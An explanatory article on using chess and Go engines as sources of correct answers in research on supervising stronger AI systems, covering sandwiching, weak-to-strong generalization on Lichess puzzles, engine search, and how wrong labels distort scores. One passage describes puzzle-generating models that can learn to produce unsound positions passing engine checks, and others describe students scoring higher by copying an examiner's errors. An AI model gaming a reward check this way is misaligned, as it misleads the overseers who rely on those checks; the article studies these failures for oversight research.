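# Chess and Go Engines as Gold Labels for Studying the Supervision of Stronger AI Systems

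## Why chess and Go engines are used to study supervision

Chess and Go engines are computer programs that analyse positions and choose moves. The strongest have played well above the level of any human for years. Players use them for training and preparation, and AI researchers use them as a source of right answers in experiments on supervision.

Supervision here means the guidance and checking that people give an AI system. Developers steer today's large language models largely through human ratings. People judge the outputs, and training pushes the model towards those that score well. This works as long as raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term scalable oversight for the task of keeping supervision reliable when they no longer can. The paper also notes that this is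 difficult to study by experiment, because no system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities.

### The missing answers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. No human could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. In the paper's experiments, run at OpenAI, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. The researchers fine-tune this model (train it further on one task), collect its answers to new examples, and fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those answers, including the mistakes. If the student ends up better than its supervisor, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

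The design needs correct answers at three points. The team uses them to train the supervisor. It also uses them to train a second copy of the large model, whose score, the strong ceiling, indicates what the student could have reached. The team measures success by the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. Finally, it needs correct answers to mark the tests, because a student that disagrees with its supervisor may have surpassed it or may be wrong, and nobody can tell which without knowing the answers.

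Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that correct answers will not exist for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. They use correct answers in their experiments for scientific purposes. This causes no difficulty on most of their language tasks, because people know the right answers, but it also means that those experiments do not test the real problem, which is supervising models on tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

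### Sandwiching, and where it runs out

In 2021, Cotra proposed a partial way around the problem, called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues adopted. The researcher picks a task on which a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable performance from the model by questioning it, training it or having it criticise its own answers. They may not use any help from specialists, including written material. Only at the end do specialists evaluate the result, comparing it with what the same model achieves under their own careful supervision. Bowman and colleagues use Cotra's example of medical advice, in which people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice without consulting clinicians or textbooks. The eventual aim is a method that non-experts get right on the first attempt, so that the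 specialists' evaluation becomes unnecessary.

For their own trial they relaxed the design and used existing answer keys in place of specialists. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The human figures come from four people per task and 100 questions. The team excluded a fifth person from each group who outscored the model unaided. The one excluded from the exam task scored 84%, against 57% for the others, and the one excluded from the story task scored 89%, against 49%. The exclusions fit the design, which requires people who lack something the model has, but they also indicate how easily one capable participant can break that condition.

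*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) also measures the gap between what a model achieves under non-experts and under an expert, and treats the expert result as an approximate upper bound. Sandwiching of this kind works only while the expert knows more than the model. Once a model is better than the best specialist, the specialist may mark a correct answer wrong, and a model that has learned to agree with the specialist can outscore one that gives better answers.

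In chess and Go, an engine can provide the answers used for grading. Because the engine is stronger than the systems being studied, researchers can choose almost any skill level for the supervisor and the student. For example, a language model that plays like a beginner can supervise one that plays like a club member, with the engine as grader. All three can even play above human level. Engines generally play better the longer they search, so the same program can be the student when given a short search and the grader when given a long one.

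### How an engine works

An engine combines search, which explores possible continuations, with evaluation, which scores the positions at the end of them. From a position with White to move, the engine goes through White's legal moves, Black's replies to each, White's answers to those, and so on. The number of continuations grows too quickly to follow them all to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some point and scores each position it has reached. It then works backwards by the minimax rule, keeping the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move, until every move in the original position has a score.

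Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, speeds up its search with alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it has found that White's first candidate move guarantees an advantage of half a pawn. It then finds a Black reply to the second candidate that leaves White a pawn down. The engine skips Black's other replies to that move, which doesn't change the result because White would not choose a move that allows this one.

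Other search shortcuts are riskier. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) examines Stockfish 14 and describes two of them. Futility pruning drops lines that look much worse than an alternative already found. Late move reductions search moves far down the engine's list to less depth, on the assumption that the better moves came first. Stockfish repeats its search at increasing depth, counted in ply (one move by one player), but because of these shortcuts, a reported depth of 30 does not mean that it has examined every line of 30 ply. To score positions, older versions used a hand-written formula based on chess concepts such as the activity of the pieces. Version 12 introduced a small neural network, trained to predict what the old formula would return after a moderately deep search.

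Leela Chess Zero follows the other main design, Monte Carlo tree search. It began as an open re-creation of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. A large neural network takes in a position and returns a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The engine then builds its tree one visit at a time. At each position along the way it follows the move with the highest total of

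Q + C × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value found so far behind that move, P the policy's probability for it, N the number of visits it has had, and C a factor that controls exploration. A promising move with few visits has a large second term, so the search tries it. As visits accumulate the term shrinks and the average value decides. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. Training adjusts the value towards the final results of self-play games and the policy towards the visit counts, so that the network learns to anticipate where a longer search would go. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, pairs the same general kind of search with a network for Go.

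The two designs can disagree badly. Maharaj and colleagues gave Stockfish and Leela a composed endgame called Plaskett's Puzzle, which White wins through a long sequence that includes giving up material. After 77 seconds, at depth 30, Stockfish put White almost three pawns behind (−2.84), and the winning first move was not among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it ranked that move first and scored the position at +3.99. Leela searched 60 million positions of a slightly corrected version without finding the win, spending 92.5% of them on a capture and 7.4% on the right move. Once the testers played the right move for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million.

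Both programs have changed since 2021, and a puzzle that stumped a press room of grandmasters is not a typical position. Still, an engine's answer always depends on its version and how much it searches, and experimenters limit search to save computation. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran Leela by default at 400 visits per position, which is enough for superhuman play and fast enough to cover hundreds of thousands of positions.

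### How far engines stand above people

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. Count a win as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player stands D rating points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score, E, of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which is about 91 points from 100 games. According to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016), most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and usually fewer than five people in the world are rated above 2800.

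Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, had a rating of 2840 on the March 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation (*Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List*, 2026), and 2823 in August (ChessTV, *World ranking*, 2026). *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts Stockfish 18 first on one of its lists, with 3829. CCRL is a group of testers who play engines against each other. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is about 1,000 points, which by the Elo formula gives it an expected score of 0.997, equivalent to one draw in roughly 160 games and wins in all the others.

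Subtracting a human rating from an engine rating gives only a rough measure of the engine's lead, because engine ratings come from games between engines. Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on another CCRL list published the same day, 264 points higher than on the first. Both lists shuffle the starting positions, but in different ways. The rating site Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) gives its figures in "Celo", for computer Elo, because it holds that no realistic human numbers exist for engines of superhuman strength. The Stockfish developers, who have an interest in the result, made a more direct comparison in 2020. They estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be level with the human champion if he had a thousand times as long to think. They have improved the program a good deal since then, and they put version 19, released in September 2026, up to 44 points above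 version 18. The size of the lead is therefore uncertain, but there is no serious doubt that it exists.

Newer engines also surpass older ones. Chessdom noted that Stockfish 13, close to unbeatable in 2021, ranked 17th four years later, nearly 200 points behind the current Stockfish. By the Elo formula, the newer version would score about 0.76 points per game against it. Labels taken from the best engine of 2021 therefore came from a player that a newer engine now beats comfortably.

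### The parts an engine can play

Experiments use engines in four different ways.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of training labels | A language model trains on puzzle solutions that go back to engine analysis, as in the chess setting of Burns and colleagues. |
| Held-out examiner | Biswas and Regan, whose work Anderson and colleagues describe, compare strong players' moves with an engine's choices. |
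| Stronger adviser | An amateur picks a move after seeing the suggestions of a much stronger engine. |
| Object under test | Fluri and colleagues have Leela score a position and its mirror image and look for differences. |

Using the same engine in two of these roles at once can distort an experiment's results. If one engine both labels a student model's training data and grades the student, the student gets credit for reproducing the engine's mistakes. When an engine acts as an adviser, the experimenter needs a separate way to tell whether the advice was good, since the player who receives it usually cannot.

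When the engine itself is being tested, it has to be judged against something else, such as a stronger engine if one exists. Fluri and colleagues instead used the rule that a position and its mirror image, with the colours exchanged, must have the same true value, even if nobody knows what that value is. Such tests are worth running on superhuman programs, which have weaknesses that their ratings don't reflect. For example, opponents trained to exploit the Go engine KataGo have beaten it.

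### Three sources of truth

The rules of chess and Go settle who won a game, for example by checkmate or a count of territory. But the result doesn't show whether each move was good, because a player can win after a terrible move if the opponent answers with a worse one. Fluri and colleagues make the same point about evaluating chess programs, noting that people can easily see whether a program won but cannot judge its individual moves.

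An exact solution settles whether an individual move is correct. Every chess position has a minimax value, which is the outcome under perfect play by both sides: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Calculating this value is infeasible for most positions, even for engines. For positions with few pieces, programmers have calculated it by starting from finished games and working backwards until every position has a value. The resulting table is called a tablebase.

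Anderson and colleagues used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces to study human play. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the minimax value for the player making it, for instance by turning a win into a draw. They left out positions that were already lost, since no move can make those worse. They obtained 24.6 million decisions from about 200 million online amateur games and 880,000 from a million games between top players. No future engine can change the labels on these decisions. Even the world's best players made a fair number of blunders in these positions.

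Tablebases give exact labels only for the last phase of a chess game, and by 2016 the seven-piece version already took more than a hundred terabytes. In Go, where stones accumulate, exact solutions cover little more than very small boards and isolated endgame problems. The labels are also coarse, because two moves that both hold a draw count as equally good even if only one sets the opponent hard problems. An engine's search can sometimes supply a proof of its own. In the corrected Plaskett's Puzzle, Stockfish eventually found a forced checkmate in 15 moves, which is a proven win however the engine arrived at it.

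Where a position has not been solved exactly, the engine's judgement is the only label available. Anderson and colleagues considered using engines to label human errors but decided against it, because an engine may score one move above another even when both lead to the same result, and it is then hard to call the lower-scored move a mistake. They saw no clear-cut rule for turning evaluations into errors. Their study could discard every position with more than six pieces and still have millions left. Experiments on full games or typical puzzles cannot discard so much, so they rely on engine evaluations and risk some wrong labels.

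A gold label is an answer that an experiment treats as correct. An exact label comes from the rules, a solved position or a proven forced win. An engine label comes from an engine's analysis and is very probably right, but a longer search or a stronger engine may still overturn it.

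## How an engine's analysis becomes a label, and how often the label is wrong

An engine returns moves with scores. Experiments usually need a simpler label, such as the best move in a position, whether a move was a blunder, or a result of win, draw or loss. Researchers have to make several choices to turn the scores into a label, and each choice can change the label.

### From a position to a label

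The researcher first decides how far the engine searches, usually by setting a number of search nodes or a time limit. A time limit is less dependable, because a faster computer examines more positions in the same time. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish play itself with 10 milliseconds per move, first on a shared server and then on a laptop with a newly written program. Win and draw rates differed between the two set-ups. For their last two studies, they switched to a fixed 3,000 nodes per move.

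The number of candidate moves the engine has to score can also affect the label. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes nearly 395 million positions that Stockfish has evaluated in users' browsers. One sample entry, with White to move, includes several evaluations of the same position. A 207-million-node search that reported one line of play ranked a bishop move first, at +3.11 pawns. A 162-million-node search that reported three lines ranked a pawn move first, at +1.90, with the bishop move just behind at +1.86. The difference could come from scoring the extra lines, which uses up part of the search budget, or from users running different versions of Stockfish. Lichess recommends taking the evaluation with the greatest depth, which makes the bishop move the best one.

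The next step converts centipawns to an expected result. The formula that Lichess uses is equivalent to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

where c is the evaluation in centipawns. An evaluation of 0 gives 50%, +100 gives 59%, +300 gives 75% and +600 gives 90%. Despite its name, the figure behaves like an expected score, since even a completely drawn position gets 50%.

An expected result always depends on an assumption about who is playing, and other conversions give quite different numbers. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) reports that Lichess fitted its curve to games between players rated about 2300, while Stockfish's own conversion comes from games the engine played against itself. According to a user's forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, Stockfish's documentation equates a one-pawn advantage with a 50% chance of winning and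 an almost 50% chance of a draw. That is an expected score of about 0.75, compared with 0.59 on the Lichess curve. Stockfish at first evaluated Plaskett's Puzzle at −2.84, for which Maharaj and colleagues report a winning chance of 16.3%, while the Lichess formula gives 26%.

Leela doesn't need a curve of this kind, because its network predicts results directly. It returns q, the expected result on the scale from −1 to 1, and d, the probability of a draw. If W and L are the probabilities of a win and a loss, then q = W − L and W + d + L = 1. Adding the two equations gives q + 1 = 2W + d, and therefore

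P(win) = (q + 1 − d) / 2

Two positions with q = 0.3 can have different chances of winning and losing. If the draw probability is 0.6, the player to move wins 35% of the time and loses 5%. If it is 0.1, the player wins 60% of the time and loses 30%. A label that records only q does not distinguish these positions. Go engines such as KataGo also report a winning probability, so Go researchers don't need to convert from centipawns.

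Finally, the researcher turns the scores into a label. The best move is the one with the highest score, even if the runner-up is only four centipawns behind, as in the three-line search above. For blunders, Lichess assumes that a move can never raise a player's winning chances, because a good move was already available before the player moved, so it measures a mistake by how much the move lowers those chances. The severity of a mistake can depend on whether the researcher measures this drop in centipawns or in expected result. Falling from +9 to +7 and falling from +1 to −1 are both drops of 200 centipawns, but on the Lichess curve the first lowers the expected result by less than 4 percentage points and the second by 18.

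Either way, the researcher has to pick a cut-off, because the rules of chess don't define one. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* counts evaluations up to 200 centipawns as equality, 200 to 600 as "advantage", and 600 or more as "crushing". By these cut-offs, the sample position above is an advantage for White according to one search (+3.11) and roughly equal according to another (+1.90).

### How Lichess makes and rates its puzzles

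Lichess also publishes free chess puzzles that serve as ready-made labels. Its database held 6,057,356 of them in July 2026. To make them, Lichess went through 600 million games that already had computer analysis, picked out interesting positions and analysed these again with Stockfish at 40 million nodes each. This took more than 100 years of processor time.

The database page doesn't name an engine version. *New Puzzles are here!*, Lichess' announcement of the collection, names Stockfish 12, and *chess puzzles*, a copy of the dataset's description from October 2025, lists versions 12 to 15. The puzzle file has no column for the version, so a researcher cannot tell which solutions come from the older engines without analysing the puzzles again.

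Every move the solver has to find in a Lichess puzzle must be an "only move", meaning that any other move would make the solver's position considerably worse. The one exception is that if several moves give immediate checkmate, any of them solves the puzzle. The only-move rule makes the labels more reliable than plain "best move" labels, because a small error in the engine's scores rarely changes the answer when the second-best move is far behind. It also makes puzzles unrepresentative of chess, since many positions have several moves that are about equally good.

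Each entry in the file gives the position before the opponent's last move, followed by a list of moves. In one sample entry, Black's king moves from e8 to d7, and the puzzle starts there. White's bishop gives check on e6, the king retreats to d8, and White's queen mates on f8. A researcher who forgets to play the first listed move before showing the position would ask the model to find the opponent's mistake.

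This example ends in a forced checkmate, so the solution is certain to win. About 31% of all puzzles have checkmate as their goal, according to the counts on the themes page. Nearly all the rest aim for an advantage or a crushing advantage, and for those the engine's evaluation is the only evidence that the solution is good. Even a checkmate puzzle's label can be inexact, because another move might also win, only more slowly. A tablebase would count both moves as correct, but the puzzle accepts only one.

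Lichess bases each puzzle's difficulty rating on users' attempts to solve it. It treats each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle under Glicko-2, the rating system it also uses for ordinary games. Solving the puzzle raises the solver's rating and lowers the puzzle's, and failing does the reverse. The checkmate puzzle above had a rating of 1760 after 72 attempts. New puzzles have unstable ratings, but at launch Lichess expected them to settle within days because users attempted three million puzzles a day.

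These ratings measure how hard a puzzle is for the site's users, not whether its solution is correct. If Stockfish had missed a better move, users who played it would fail the puzzle and the puzzle's rating would go up, so a faulty puzzle would look like a hard one. Users can also vote on puzzles, but Lichess asks them whether they enjoyed the puzzle and which themes fit it.

### Comparing engines with exact answers

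In positions with few pieces, tablebases let researchers count an engine's mistakes directly. Anderson and colleagues used them to count human mistakes and study what makes a blunder likely. Players generally erred more often when more of the available moves were blunders. When only one move preserved the result, they erred more often the more legal moves they had. Features of the position predicted blunders considerably better than the player's rating or remaining time. Human errors are therefore spread unevenly over positions, which matters when a human or a weak model supplies the labels.

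Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela in the same way. They generated every legal position for endgames with three or four pieces, counting the kings, and treated symmetrical positions as one. They left out positions where every move leads to the same result. They defined a mistake as the human study did, so a slow win counted as correct. They compared a strong network with a weak one from the beginning of its training, each playing without search and with 400 visits per move. The total mistakes across all the endgames, about 20.7 million positions, were as follows.

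| Leela network | Without search | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With search, the strong network made about one mistake per 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. More than half of its mistakes came from endgames where each side has a king and a pawn. They occurred only in positions where the forced win, or the loss that follows a wrong move, was many moves away.

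More search usually helped, but not always. In one position, the strong network's policy gave the highest probability to the winning pawn move, but with up to 1,600 visits the search chose a king move that only draws. It settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700 visits. In another position, both the policy and the search chose a king move to c3 that draws, although two other king moves win. Leela switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 visits.

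Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, also tested Stockfish 15.1 and some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Leela's rates are several times higher than the strong network's rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different versions and endgames. Both engines made far fewer mistakes with 400 nodes of search, which the team tested in four endgames.

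In endgames with a queen and rook against a single pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions that Stockfish misplayed without search, but in only 57.5% of those it played correctly. Human players rarely miss the chance to capture such a pawn.

All these figures apply to positions with at most five pieces. For openings and middlegames, the evidence consists of individual positions in which someone has proved the engine wrong.

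Leela, for example, failed on the corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle. Maharaj and colleagues report that after searching 60 million positions, it scored all of its top five moves as losing and ranked the winning move fourth, with an estimated winning chance of 4.9%. White gets nothing back for the sacrificed material until checkmate, so the score changes only once the search reaches the end of the line. Stockfish needed 500 million nodes even with the first move played for it, more than twelve times as many as Lichess uses for a puzzle. An experiment that labelled this position with an ordinary search budget would very probably record a forced win as a loss.

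Plaskett's Puzzle is a composed position, but *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a similar failure in a position from a game between Stockfish 12 and Leela. White had a forced checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy gave a different move the highest probability, and its search missed the mate even after more than a million nodes. Zhou and Riis note that a conventional engine's alpha-beta search would typically find it almost instantly.

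Zhou and Riis mainly study parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. In some chess endgames the player who has to move loses, so the result depends on who runs out of harmless moves first, and one extra move reverses it. Nim has this property in a pure form. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis point out that covering a small part of a Nim position can remove all information about who is winning. A partly covered chess board usually still gives some information. Neural networks find parity hard to learn, and Zhou and Riis report that an AlphaZero-style program trained on Nim plays well only on small boards.

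They also examined a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value estimate was right, however, at about a 90% chance of winning after the correct move, and the search switched to that move after only a few nodes. Search corrects most failures of this kind, as it does in the tablebase studies, but not all of them, as the forced mate in five shows.

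Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible results from the starting position, often by steering the game into familiar positions, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. Engine ratings come from whole games, so they mostly measure how close an engine is to being a champion. Labelling needs an expert, because the experimenter picks the positions and the engine can't avoid the ones it handles badly.

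### Engine scores and the results of games

Researchers could also label a position by counting how often each side wins from it. Two studies from 2026 indicate where such labels differ from an engine's evaluation and how many games the labels require.

Park, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, collected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero. These positions occurred 16.1 million times in a sample of half of Lichess's games from October 2025. Park predicted White's score in each game from the players' ratings and the time limit, then measured how far the actual results from each position deviated from the prediction. To rule out chance, Park split the players' accounts into two groups and checked whether positions that favoured White in one group also did so in the other. The slope between the two groups' deviations was 0.69, where 0 would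 mean no relation and 1 would mean the deviations carried over fully. It rose to 0.94 for the most popular positions.

The typical deviation was small, about two percentage points of White's score. Players choose their openings and may know some of them better than their rating suggests, so the study cannot show that the positions cause the difference. Nor does it show that Stockfish was wrong, because a position can be a draw with perfect play and still be harder for one side. Park found that the side with the worse results also thought for longer. An evaluation of zero may be a good label for the outcome under best play, but it is a worse label for how people will score.

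Estimates from games also suffer from sampling error, which Flick and colleagues studied. They ran 17,400 games in which Stockfish 15.1 played itself at three reduced strengths. In each game the first move was fixed, either one of ten openings for White or one of ten replies for Black, with 290 games for each opening at each strength. The most successful opening changed from one strength to another, but two of the leads were only a single game, and statistical tests found no reliable evidence that the best opening depends on how well the players play.

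A win rate of 45% over 290 games has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. When the researchers simulated the study, they assumed that the openings' true win rates varied with a standard deviation of three points, about the same size. In these simulations, the opening with the best record was truly the best only about 44% of the time. A label such as "best opening" based on a few hundred games per candidate would therefore be wrong more often than right. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

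### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose an experiment uses yes/no questions, such as whether a move is a blunder, and that the labels are wrong 2% of the time, independently of the player's own errors. The player gets credit when both the answer and the label are right, and also when both are wrong, since there are only two possible answers. If a is the player's true accuracy and e the error rate of the labels, then

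measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a(1 − 2e) + e

If 2% of labels are wrong, a player with a true accuracy of 95% is measured at 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.02 = 93.2%, and one with 80% at 78.8%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 14.4. If 10% of labels were wrong, it would shrink to 12 points. Independent errors of this kind make differences look smaller but don't reverse the order of two players.

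Errors in the test labels affect every model in the same systematic way, unlike the chance differences between openings that Flick and colleagues had to worry about. Independent errors at rate e multiply both the gap between weak supervisor and strong ceiling and the part of it that the student closes by 1 − 2e, so the share of the gap closed, which weak-to-strong experiments report, stays the same.

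If the label is a best move, chosen from perhaps thirty legal moves, a player who errs will rarely pick the same wrong move as the label, so the second term in the formula is close to zero. Players with true accuracies of 95% and 80% would score about 93.1% and 78.4%, a gap of 14.7 points.

The 2% error rate is only an assumption. In small endgames, engines without search have error rates close to 2%, and engines with search have far lower ones. The rate for full positions is unknown, and it probably varies a good deal with the search budget and the type of position.

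### When the student shares the examiner's errors

The calculation assumes that the player's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. This is often false when the player is a model that learned from an engine.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, 20 of them with the wrong label, and two students each miss 30 of the correctly labelled questions. The first student answers all 20 mislabelled questions correctly, so it gets 970 questions right but scores only 950. The second has learned the errors in the labels and repeats all 20, so it gets 950 right but scores 970. The worse student gets the higher score, and adding more questions would not correct this.

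A student can pick up the examiner's errors most directly by training on its labels, but it can also pick them up when an engine's judgement serves as a training reward. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), for example, describes models that learned from Lichess puzzles and then received rewards for new puzzles that passed engine checks, including a check that only one move wins. Such a model can learn to produce unsound positions that pass the engine's checks, and testing it with the same checks would not reveal the errors.

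The risk also exists when one engine supplies both the answers, from a short search, and the labels, from a long one. Haque and colleagues describe a position where the king move to c3 only draws. Leela chose that move both without search and with 1,600 visits, so labels from the 1,600-visit search would have marked the mistake as correct.

Using two different engines reduces the problem but may not remove it. In the study by Sadmine and colleagues, Stockfish and Leela had their two highest error rates in the same two types of position. In drawn endgames with a queen against a rook, Stockfish without search erred in 9.6% of positions and Leela in 4.6%. In drawn endgames with a bishop and knight against a pawn, the rates were 7.5% and 3.6%. The engines didn't necessarily fail in the same individual positions, but their errors clearly depended on the type of position.

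Even if the errors are independent, an engine label loses its value as the student approaches the engine's strength. The engine is almost always right when a much weaker student disagrees with it, but when the two are equally strong, a disagreement gives no evidence of which one is wrong. The table applies the formula above to labels that are wrong 2% of the time.

| Student's true error rate | Measured accuracy | Disagreements in which the label is wrong |
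|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 93.2% | 28% |
| 2% | 96.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 67% |

In the last row, the student is better than the engine that grades it, and two thirds of the errors counted against the student are the engine's. A perfect student would score 98%. A student that shares the engine's errors can score higher, so a score close to 100% may mean that the student imitates the engine well rather than plays well.

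Researchers can try to reduce label errors by giving the examiner a much longer search, using a newer engine, or keeping only positions whose label is stable. Park accepted a position as equal only if Stockfish's evaluations at the last three search depths agreed to within 50 centipawns, and also scored the positions with Leela. Such filters lower the error rate but discard many positions. Of the popular positions that a quick search had placed within half a pawn of equality, only 22% met Park's stricter conditions. The positions removed because their evaluation keeps changing are likely to be the difficult ones, where a student's advantage over a weaker examiner would be most likely to show.

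## Chess puzzles: training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Lichess has a large number of chess puzzles, each with a difficulty rating and an answer that is very probably right. Burns and colleagues used them in December 2023, in the study that named weak-to-strong generalization. In their other tasks, which covered language questions and predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the model chose between two options, so a guess was right half the time. In the chess task, the strong model had to write the move itself, and a random legal move would rarely be the solution.

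### The design

The models were all from the GPT-4 series. They share the same architecture and training text, but training the largest, GPT-4, took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. All were base models, which continue a text and have had no further training as assistants.

The training text included chess games written as lists of moves, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues wrote the puzzles in the same form, listing every move up to the position, and had the model write the next one. In one example, a puzzle rated 695, the list ends with a white rook moving to c1. In the solution, Black's queen captures the rook, White's bishop takes the queen, and Black's remaining rook gives checkmate on e1. The team scored only the first move, so the model just had to write the queen's capture of the rook.

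The experiment had five steps:

1. The team fine-tuned a small model on 50,000 randomly chosen puzzles with their Lichess solutions. This model became the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor answered 50,000 other puzzles. It used greedy decoding, which means that it always wrote the most probable continuation, so each puzzle got a single move as its label.
3. The team fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on these answers.
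4. It fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on gold labels to find the strong ceiling.
5. The models answered 5,000 new puzzles, and their score was the share of correct first moves.

Each training run lasted five epochs, with no early stopping. The supervisor labelled puzzles outside its own training set, because it might have memorised the solutions to familiar ones and looked stronger than it was. The labels did not include the supervisor's confidence, whereas on the language tasks the student received the supervisor's probabilities.

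### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues express the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a hypothetical example, the supervisor solves 30% of the test puzzles, the student 42% and the ceiling model 70%. The student closes 12 points of the 40-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 12/40, or 0.30. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

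PGR depends on the ceiling as well as the student's accuracy. If an even larger student also solves 42% but has a ceiling of 80%, PGR falls to 12/50, or 0.24. PGR also becomes unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. With 5,000 test puzzles, a score of 42% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by only 0.025 in the first example, but by 0.2 if the ceiling is five points above the supervisor's accuracy.

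### What happened on chess

With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and the students' accuracy hardly changed with their size. PGR rose substantially with larger supervisors and could exceed 40% when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on the language tasks they recovered more. The chess accuracy curves are also concave in student size, which Burns and colleagues describe as possible inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one.

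The chess results suggest that training directly on weak labels works worst when a small model supervises a very large one. This is discouraging, because people supervising a superhuman model would be in the small model's position.

The team then tried bootstrapping, which avoids the large gap between the weak supervisor and the strong student by taking several smaller steps. The weak model labeled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which learned from them and labeled a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the next. The team ran three rounds, with two intermediate models before the final student. Only the original supervisor trained on gold labels.

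The invented example shows why this might help. Suppose the two intermediate models have ceilings of 45% and 58%, and every step recovers 40% of its own gap. The first intermediate model then reaches 36%, the second 44.8% and the final student about 55%. The final student's PGR, measured against the original supervisor, is 0.62, compared with 0.30 for direct training. The calculation assumes that each step works equally well, but this may not be true because every model in the chain also passes on some of its mistakes.

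In the experiment, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had flattened out without bootstrapping. The paper reports small improvements from bootstrapping on the language tasks and none on predicting people's preferences. That fits the explanation, since PGR on those tasks did not shrink as the gap between supervisor and student grew.

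The team also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident about. On both language tasks and chess, this helped only when the weak labels were very inaccurate (around 60% correct), and it stopped helping once their accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

### Students that training made worse

The models could play some chess before fine-tuning because they had learned from games in their training text. Burns and colleagues measured this ability by giving each model the same move lists before fine-tuning and scoring its next move. Larger models scored higher. Some models fine-tuned on the answers of much weaker models did worse than they had without fine-tuning.

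PGR does not measure this, because it measures improvement from the supervisor's score, not from the student's score before training. If the large model in the invented example had solved 45% of the puzzles before training and 42% after, its PGR would still be 0.30, even though training had lowered its score by three percentage points. A comparison with the no-fine-tuning baseline is therefore also necessary for any task that the student may already know.

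A large model's training text included many moves by players rated 1800 or higher, so the model had probably seen better chess than its weakest supervisors could teach it. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether weak labels can bring out knowledge the model already has. But a future superhuman model may have no comparable record of superhuman work to learn from.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Across all their tasks, agreement was high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the students copied some of its mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right 30% of the time and its student agrees with it 50% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer to at least 20% of the questions, because they can agree on the right answer at most 30% of the time.

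On chess puzzles, larger students agreed with their supervisors less, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. Lower agreement helps only if the students disagree where the supervisor is wrong. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed flat as the students grew, so the larger students' extra disagreements brought no net gain.

### Training on easy puzzles, testing on hard ones

A weak supervisor gives its student more wrong labels on hard puzzles than on easy ones. To study the effect of difficulty without these errors, Burns and colleagues trained models on gold labels for easy puzzles only. They set the upper limit at six different ratings, from 800 to 1300, and defined hard puzzles as those rated 2000 or above. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one limited to ratings below 800, for which only 25,000 were available.

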